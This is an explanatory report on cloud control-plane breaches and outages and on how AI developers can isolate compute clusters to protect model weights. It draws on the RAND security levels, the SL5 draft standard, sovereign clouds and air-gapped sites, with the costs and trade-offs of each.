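Cloud One, which contractors run for the Air Force, combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. It runs scores of applications, including one that collates air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Its control plane is therefore a layer that a customer has built on top of four clouds, and nothing in the story suggests that the intruders entered the providers' own control planes.

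Spreading work over several providers is a common defence against outages, because if one fails, the others should continue. But staff still need to manage all the clouds, and a single tool for doing so can hold authority over every one of them. If the source is right about the control plane, an intruder who got into it might have been able to reach all four of the Air Force's clouds, even though the clouds could fail separately.

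The response to the breach disrupted work much as a control plane outage would, and an outsider could have mistaken it for a technical failure. Staff could not update applications already on the platform, so they could not install security fixes when companies had just disclosed a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. The Air Force also paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, and one source said that some users had lost their administrator rights.

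### AWS and Google

No public report describes attackers using a shared AWS or Google control plane to enter many customers' accounts. Researchers have shown that flaws allowing this kind of access were possible at both companies.

The clearest AWS example is from Glue, a service that prepares data for analysis. In January 2022 the security company Orca announced that its researchers had gained administrative powers over the service's internal systems in a region. Customers let Glue act in their accounts through roles, and Orca found it could take on such roles in accounts other than its own. AWS fixed the flaw within days. It then searched its logs back to the service's launch in 2017 and found that only the researchers had used the flaw, in accounts they owned. AWS said how far back it had looked, which makes this much stronger evidence than a company's statement that it has seen no abuse.

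In January 2026, Wiz reported a mistake in how AWS automatically built some of its public software, including the JavaScript software development kit used by the AWS management website. The mistake could have given an attacker a different kind of authority, the ability to change that software at its source. AWS reported no effect on customers. As with other software updates, an outage would not have revealed this authority.

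Tenable, another security company, found a similar risk at Google in 2024. A flaw in how Google installed software for Cloud Composer, which schedules data-processing jobs, could have let an attacker run code on millions of servers, by Tenable's estimate. Tenable sells security products, so it has a reason to estimate high. Google fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

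Intruders have also broken into Google. In 2010 The New York Times reported that they had taken source code for the system that signed users in to Google's services. They do not appear to have taken passwords. The code could have helped them look for weaknesses, but it did not by itself let them sign in as anyone.

Most of the Azure entries described above exist only because Microsoft began in 2024 to publish catalogue entries for serious cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. A provider that repaired similar flaws silently would look safer, so Azure's long list doesn't show that it is less secure than its rivals. The 2023 theft is stronger evidence against Microsoft, because the Board compared Microsoft's practices directly with those of other providers.

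### How far the break-ins reached

| Case | Known use by attackers | Customers within reach | Regions | Partitions or similar boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Yes | At least 22 organisations | Victims worldwide | Crossed from consumer to business accounts |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | No | Virtually every tenant | Worldwide | Probably stopped at national clouds |
| AWS Glue flaw, 2022 | No, only by researchers | Other Glue customers | At least one | Not reported |
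| Azure API Management, 2026 | Yes | Number not disclosed | Victims in Norway and elsewhere | Not disclosed |
| Entra Connect Health, 2026 | Yes | Number not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cloud One, 2026 | Yes, according to unnamed sources | One, with scores of applications | Not disclosed | Spans four providers |

At least three of the break-ins, those involving the signing key, API Management and Entra Connect Health, crossed from one customer to another. Regional boundaries gave little protection in the two main identity cases, because the same sign-in system served customers wherever they kept their data. No case in the table is known to have crossed between separate partitions of one provider's cloud, although half of the accounts of these cases don't cover this.

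The 2025 Entra ID flaw could have reached at least as widely as the Front Door outages. The known break-ins were far smaller, but their size can be a misleading guide to what attackers could have reached, because an intruder chooses targets while a crash hits everyone who depends on the system. Storm-0558 seems to have picked people whose email would interest a government. It has 22 known victim organisations, but the key it used could presumably have opened many more mailboxes.

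Break-ins also take far longer to notice than outages, because customers see nothing unusual when someone else reads their data. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's monitoring alerted engineers seven minutes after the first Front Door server crashed. The State Department took about a month to notice the theft of its email, and Microsoft took 109 days to find the flaw in Entra Connect Health.

### Did anyone take model weights?

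None of the confirmed break-ins is known to have exposed model weights. Storm-0558 read email, and the Entra Connect Health attackers read contact details and other basic information about tenants. The API Management attackers looked for credentials, and Microsoft has not said what those credentials could be used to access. If an AI developer had stored a key to its model files there, the attackers could have used it to copy the weights, but no victim has reported this. It isn't known whether the Cloud One intruders took anything.

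Researchers have come closer. In November 2024 Palo Alto Networks described flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. In a test, Palo Alto's researchers used a harmful model to copy other customised models from the same project. They did not cross into another customer's project, and Google fixed the flaws. Earlier that year Wiz found that it could have reached other customers' private models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and runs AI models, but that flaw was in Hugging Face's own shared service, not in the control plane of a large cloud.

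The lack of a known theft is only moderately reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a training job would continue as before. To detect a theft, the developer would need records of who had read the weights, starting from before the intruder arrived.

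## How far can a cluster be separated, and what do weight-security standards ask?

A developer can cut a cluster off from every outside control plane, but not from the people and companies that build, update and maintain it. Each step of separation has drawbacks, and the steps that prevent outages are mostly different from those that keep intruders away from the model weights.

| Step | Effect on availability | Who loses authority | Who keeps it |
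|---|---|---|---|
| Regional addresses and spare servers | Everyday work no longer needs Northern Virginia | Nobody | Whoever controls the central permission system |
| Customer-held keys and confidential computing | The cluster needs one more system, which holds the keys | The provider's storage systems and most of its staff | Chip makers, and anyone who can attack the chips physically |
| A separate partition | The cluster no longer needs the commercial partition's sign-in and permissions | Anyone who has only commercial credentials | Whoever writes the shared software |
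| A sovereign cloud | The cluster can run without staff or systems abroad | Operating staff abroad | The software's authors, and perhaps the parent company |
| An air-gapped site | The cluster needs no outside network | Anyone who could reach it only over a network | Suppliers, and people with access to the site |

### Regional addresses and spare servers

The cheapest step is to prepare the cluster so that it needs no changes during an outage. The developer gets credentials through regional addresses, creates storage and permissions in advance, and pays for spare servers. This approach is called static stability, and AWS re:Post describes it as the most effective way to depend less on control planes in Northern Virginia.

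The cost of spare servers depends on what failure they need to cover. In AWS's example, running nine servers when six are enough costs 50% more but covers the loss of a zone. Five spares for a 1,000-server training job, enough to cover the 14 hours of launch problems in October 2025, add 0.5%. Surviving the loss of the job's zone would probably require a second cluster of the same size, because the chips in a training job usually have to be close together.

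BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* proposes testing such preparations by asking whether recovery needed the failed system. The checks include whether credentials still worked, whether staff had another way to communicate, and whether information about the outage came from outside the provider.

Spare servers take no authority away from anyone, because IAM in Northern Virginia can still change permissions in Ireland.

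### Keys the provider does not hold

If the developer encrypts its weights with a key that the provider doesn't have, the provider's storage contains only unreadable data. But AI chips normally compute with unencrypted weights, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere in the provider's data centre. Confidential computing aims to keep the decrypted weights inside protected hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It describes chips that would work roughly as follows.

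1. The chip records which firmware, or built-in software, it has started with. It signs the record with a secret key stored in its hardware.
2. The developer's key system checks the signature and the firmware.
3. If both are acceptable, the key system gives the chip access to the key for the weights.
4. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory and decrypts the weights there.
5. The chip encrypts sensitive data again before the server can export it.

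An administrator with full control of the server should then be unable to read the weights. Current chips don't fully achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data through a sequence of permitted operations, even if each is harmless by itself.

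In 2024, RAND found similar gaps in physical protection, but the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights.

The arrangement slightly increases the risk of an outage. If the developer's key system fails, a running job can continue, but a replacement server can't load the weights.

Providers also restrict their own staff's access. AWS's servers use its Nitro System, which physically and logically restricts access, according to ADMIN Magazine's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Now Generally Available* (2026). AWS says its staff cannot log in to the machines that run customers' Nitro-based servers. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap in that claim. However, AWS still writes and updates the Nitro software, and it keeps the authority that comes with those updates even if its staff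 cannot log in.

### A separate partition

Moving the cluster to another AWS partition separates its access control further, because each partition has its own IAM. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials for the commercial partition can't use them in the GovCloud partition. An IAM failure in Northern Virginia also shouldn't prevent permission changes in GovCloud.

The separation makes ordinary work harder. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) warns that staff need a second management website and second sets of accounts and credentials. They can't use a role from one partition in the other or directly link the partitions' private networks. The consultancy suggests connecting both partitions to an outside identity provider, such as Okta. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the identity provider may be able to sign in to both partitions.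 RAND notes that Okta had a breach in 2022 that began at one of its suppliers.

Some of AWS's tools for copying data between regions also don't work across partitions, according to AWS's *Partitions*. A developer that trains a model in GovCloud and serves it to customers from commercial regions must move the weights another way, and then has a copy in each partition. RAND warns that thieves can take a less secure copy even when the main one is well protected. The GovCloud partition therefore fully protects the weights only if every copy stays inside it.

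Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* lists AWS's partitions, including one for US intelligence agencies, and claims that they can communicate over the internet but "nothing else overlaps". That claim is too strong, because every GovCloud account is linked to a commercial account through which AWS bills the customer. The partitions also appear to run much of the same software. AWS's documentation for China and for the European Sovereign Cloud describes IAM in almost identical words, with the same division between control plane and data plane.

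A malicious change to shared source code could therefore reach every partition that installs the new version. RAND cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used one supplier's software to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. A partition also doesn't protect against a flaw in chips or servers that AWS buys for all its regions.

For one of its AI services in GovCloud, AWS makes the narrower promise in *Newsletter Issue 06* that no customer data leaves the partition, including queries, uploaded documents and the model's answers. The promise covers where data goes, but not who can change the software that handles it.

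### Did other partitions keep working in October 2025?

The outage probably did not affect GovCloud or China, but AWS did not report on them separately in its account. Its statement that Redshift's failed lookups in Northern Virginia affected customers in all AWS regions seems to include them.

However, GovCloud's users have no records in the commercial partition's IAM. If Redshift in GovCloud had sent its lookups to Northern Virginia, those lookups should have failed every day, not just during the outage. So AWS most likely meant all its commercial regions.

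GovCloud customers may have been unable to open new accounts, because account creation depends on Northern Virginia. The European Sovereign Cloud provides no evidence, since it opened three months after the outage. AWS reported only management problems for Outposts racks on customers' premises. A site with no outside connection can't lose outside services because its design doesn't use them, though no published measurement from such a site confirms this.

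Even if every other partition worked perfectly that night, this would be weak evidence that partitions protect against the original fault. If GovCloud and China ran the same DNS automation for DynamoDB, they had the same defect, and the timing that triggered it just didn't occur there. AWS switched the automation off "worldwide" but did not say whether this included the other partitions.

AWS could settle the question by publishing the hourly share of requests that failed in each partition during the outage. Microsoft could do the same for its national clouds during the Front Door failures. Neither set of figures would show whether a provider could send a harmful update to a partition that stayed up.

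### The European Sovereign Cloud

In January 2026, AWS opened the European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, a partition with additional limits on who runs it and where. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*, only EU residents operate it, and it has its own billing and IAM. Amazon says it has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU and could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Patience (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*, reports that the project took four years and is a 7.8 billion euro investment.

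Amazon has also prepared for a long separation. In exceptional cases, authorised staff in the EU can use a replica of the source code to maintain the services. The need for a replica suggests that AWS normally develops the code elsewhere, so routine updates probably come from the engineers who write them for other partitions. If those updates stopped, the EU staff would have to write security fixes for a very large system that other people built.

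The Cloud Security Alliance considers corporate ownership the only remaining tie to the United States. That tie could still matter, because US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* reports that Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee French data in EU data centres would be protected from such access. The article argues that AWS and Google are subject to the same laws.

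AWS has given its sovereign cloud a separate parent company, led by EU citizens and subject to local law. Whether this would be enough to resist a US order is a legal question that can't be answered from the cloud's technical design.

A sovereign cloud adds less protection against weight theft than its name suggests. Fewer people can operate it than can operate an ordinary partition, but living in the EU doesn't make an employee harder to bribe or trick.

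### No outside connection

An air-gapped site, such as one that runs the disconnected version of Google's cloud, must have its own control plane. A failure in a distant region can't reach the site over a network, and an intruder can't sign in remotely.

People, equipment and software still have to enter a separated cluster. RAND describes reports about Stuxnet, malware that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the site with a USB device, and attacked five suppliers beforehand. In 2008, a USB device left in a car park at a US base in the Middle East infected Defense Department computers.

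Firmware is another way into a cluster. Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This would stop an intruder on the site from installing a modified version, but the manufacturer would still control which firmware every chip could run. Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, the site's owner could test each update and decide when to install it.

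### What RAND asks of a cloud provider

The usual vocabulary for these protections comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it means for cloud use |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A standard cloud is acceptable |
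| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A standard cloud's guarded buildings are sufficient |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A cloud network for sensitive data, on machines that other organisations don't share |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate systems, in at least a separate room |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

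The change comes at SL3, where RAND gives "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS" as an example for the network and requires that "No third-party service has access to the weights." Read strictly, the access rule would be hard to meet on any rented cluster where the provider's systems could reach the weights. RAND does allow outside suppliers, but if a supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material, its security must be "commensurate with that of the organization".

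RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements of SL4, although a more specialised service might. SL4 also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 1.6 kilobytes a second, so an intruder would need 20 years to send out a full copy. But a compressed or partial copy could be useful to a thief, so RAND advises setting such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

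Such a limit has the unusual advantage that an intruder who has taken over the control plane could change every permission and still be unable to send more data than the cable can carry. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously interfere with legitimate work.

RAND's levels cover only theft of the weights and leave out attacks that change a model or make it unavailable. A developer could therefore meet SL3 with a cluster that stops whenever a distant control plane fails. RAND also presents the levels as a rough guide rather than a certification standard, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

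### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues work on the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a usable standard. Version 0.1 of the draft standard, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It aims to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Unlike RAND's levels, the draft covers the integrity and availability of models as well as theft.

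The draft has no separate requirement for a cloud provider's control plane, but several of its rules would exclude an ordinary one.

The draft states that "External network connections are prohibited", so a control plane in Northern Virginia couldn't manage the cluster, although a provider could perhaps install a separate control plane inside the protected network. The draft also repeats guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that controls on information flow apply to "control plane traffic (e.g., routing and DNS)".

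The draft requires AI chips to authenticate each other "without host-mediated trust", meaning that a chip must not rely on its host server to confirm which other chips are genuine. This would prevent an intruder who controlled the servers from receiving the weights simply by adding a false chip to the cluster.

The rule for provider staff is equally strict. Vendors and anyone else without SenL-5, the draft's highest internal clearance, would need "continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, with all activities logged". Many operations on the weights would also need approval from two people.

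Inside the isolated network, the systems that use the weights would form a smaller "Weight Enclave" in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run there. Large transfers to another enclave would have to go on encrypted physical media, which conflicts with training across distant sites, as in Microsoft's Fairwater network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which separate sites would train independently and exchange results once a day on physical media.

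Connections between other parts of the network would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. This makes theft harder but outages more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking each device, and each device works 99.9% of the time. The attacker's chance of breaking both is 0.01%, but the connection works 99.8% of the time, so its expected downtime rises from about 9 to 17.5 hours a year. The draft does not specify how to add spare devices.

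### Other standards and the developers' own policies

The Foundation for American Innovation's recent *Data Center Security Standards for AI* addresses management systems more directly. It recommends that operators "Categorize the management plane as a Tier-0 network", which means giving it the strongest protection. It also recommends that they "isolate management networks" and secure access to the small controllers that let staff operate servers remotely, even when the main system is off.

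The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms that prohibit remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. This would prevent intruders from using these accounts remotely, but in an outage it could also force an engineer to travel to the site for a repair that would otherwise take minutes.

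AI developers have published much less about how far they trust their cloud providers. The scaling policy Anthropic applied in May 2025 required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The policy did not list which of a provider's employees or systems Anthropic trusted. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

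In *Security*, a talk given that same month, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. If so, most had not fully reached the level at which RAND expects something like GovCloud. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI later contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, so their participation is not a commitment by either company.

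### What separation costs

A separated cluster gets new services and equipment later. The European Sovereign Cloud opened with just over 90 services, far fewer than AWS's commercial regions offer. Servers with Nvidia's B200 chips reached the eastern GovCloud region in June 2026, according to AWS's *Newsletter Issue 02* (2026), about a year after AWS began renting them commercially. For a company trying to train the most capable model, a year's delay could matter more than any missing service.

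Security fixes can also take longer on an air-gapped network, because someone has to obtain each fix, test it, carry it in and install it. At SL3, RAND expects an organisation to install critical fixes on production systems within seven days. Isolation makes many flaws harder to exploit, which gives staff more time, but an insider could still use an unpatched flaw.

Recovery is harder at SL5 because RAND puts security ahead of availability, which rules out some of the usual shortcuts. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to investigate a critical fault. RAND also calls for encryption keys that nobody can recover by another route. This removes one way to steal the weights, but a developer that loses the keys could lose its own weights.

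The SL5 draft's rule of one building per enclave also means that a single attack like the March 2026 drone strikes in the United Arab Emirates could stop everything in the enclave. The developer could keep a second copy at another enclave, but would have to protect it equally well.

Staffing may be the hardest requirement to meet. RAND's SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation, whichever is larger. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest clearance to be present in protected areas. Covering two posts around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays, illness or escorting vendors. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for this work without government help.

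### The case for a large provider

A large provider can spread the cost of a good security team over many customers. RAND recommends that small and medium-sized organisations rely on large, trusted security platforms. At its lower security levels, it also advises most organisations against building their own sign-in systems, because doing so is more likely to create new weaknesses than remove existing ones. Only organisations with very large resources are likely to gain from customised protections.

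Some of the cases already described support this view. Microsoft quickly fixed the 2025 Entra ID flaw for every customer at once, and AWS had years of records to search after the Glue flaw. A laboratory that ran its own identity system might lack both the engineers to make such a fix and the records to check for earlier abuse.

The same central control can also expose many customers at once, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key did in 2023. A key stolen from a laboratory's own system would not have opened other companies' mailboxes. But that system might have been easier to break into, which could leave the laboratory worse off, because it cares about the chance of losing its own weights, not the number of other victims.

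No public data compares how often attackers break into laboratories' own systems and into large clouds. Such a comparison would be difficult because both kinds of organisation can miss thefts, and neither has to publicly report every theft it finds.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that reaching SL5, one of the most demanding standards, will require cooperation from the largest cloud companies. A provider could, for example, build and maintain an isolated cluster under the developer's supervision. The provider's staff would be escorted, and the cluster would have no remote connection to the provider's ordinary control plane. The developer would keep much of the provider's expertise but lose its fastest form of help, an engineer who can sign in from anywhere to fix a problem.
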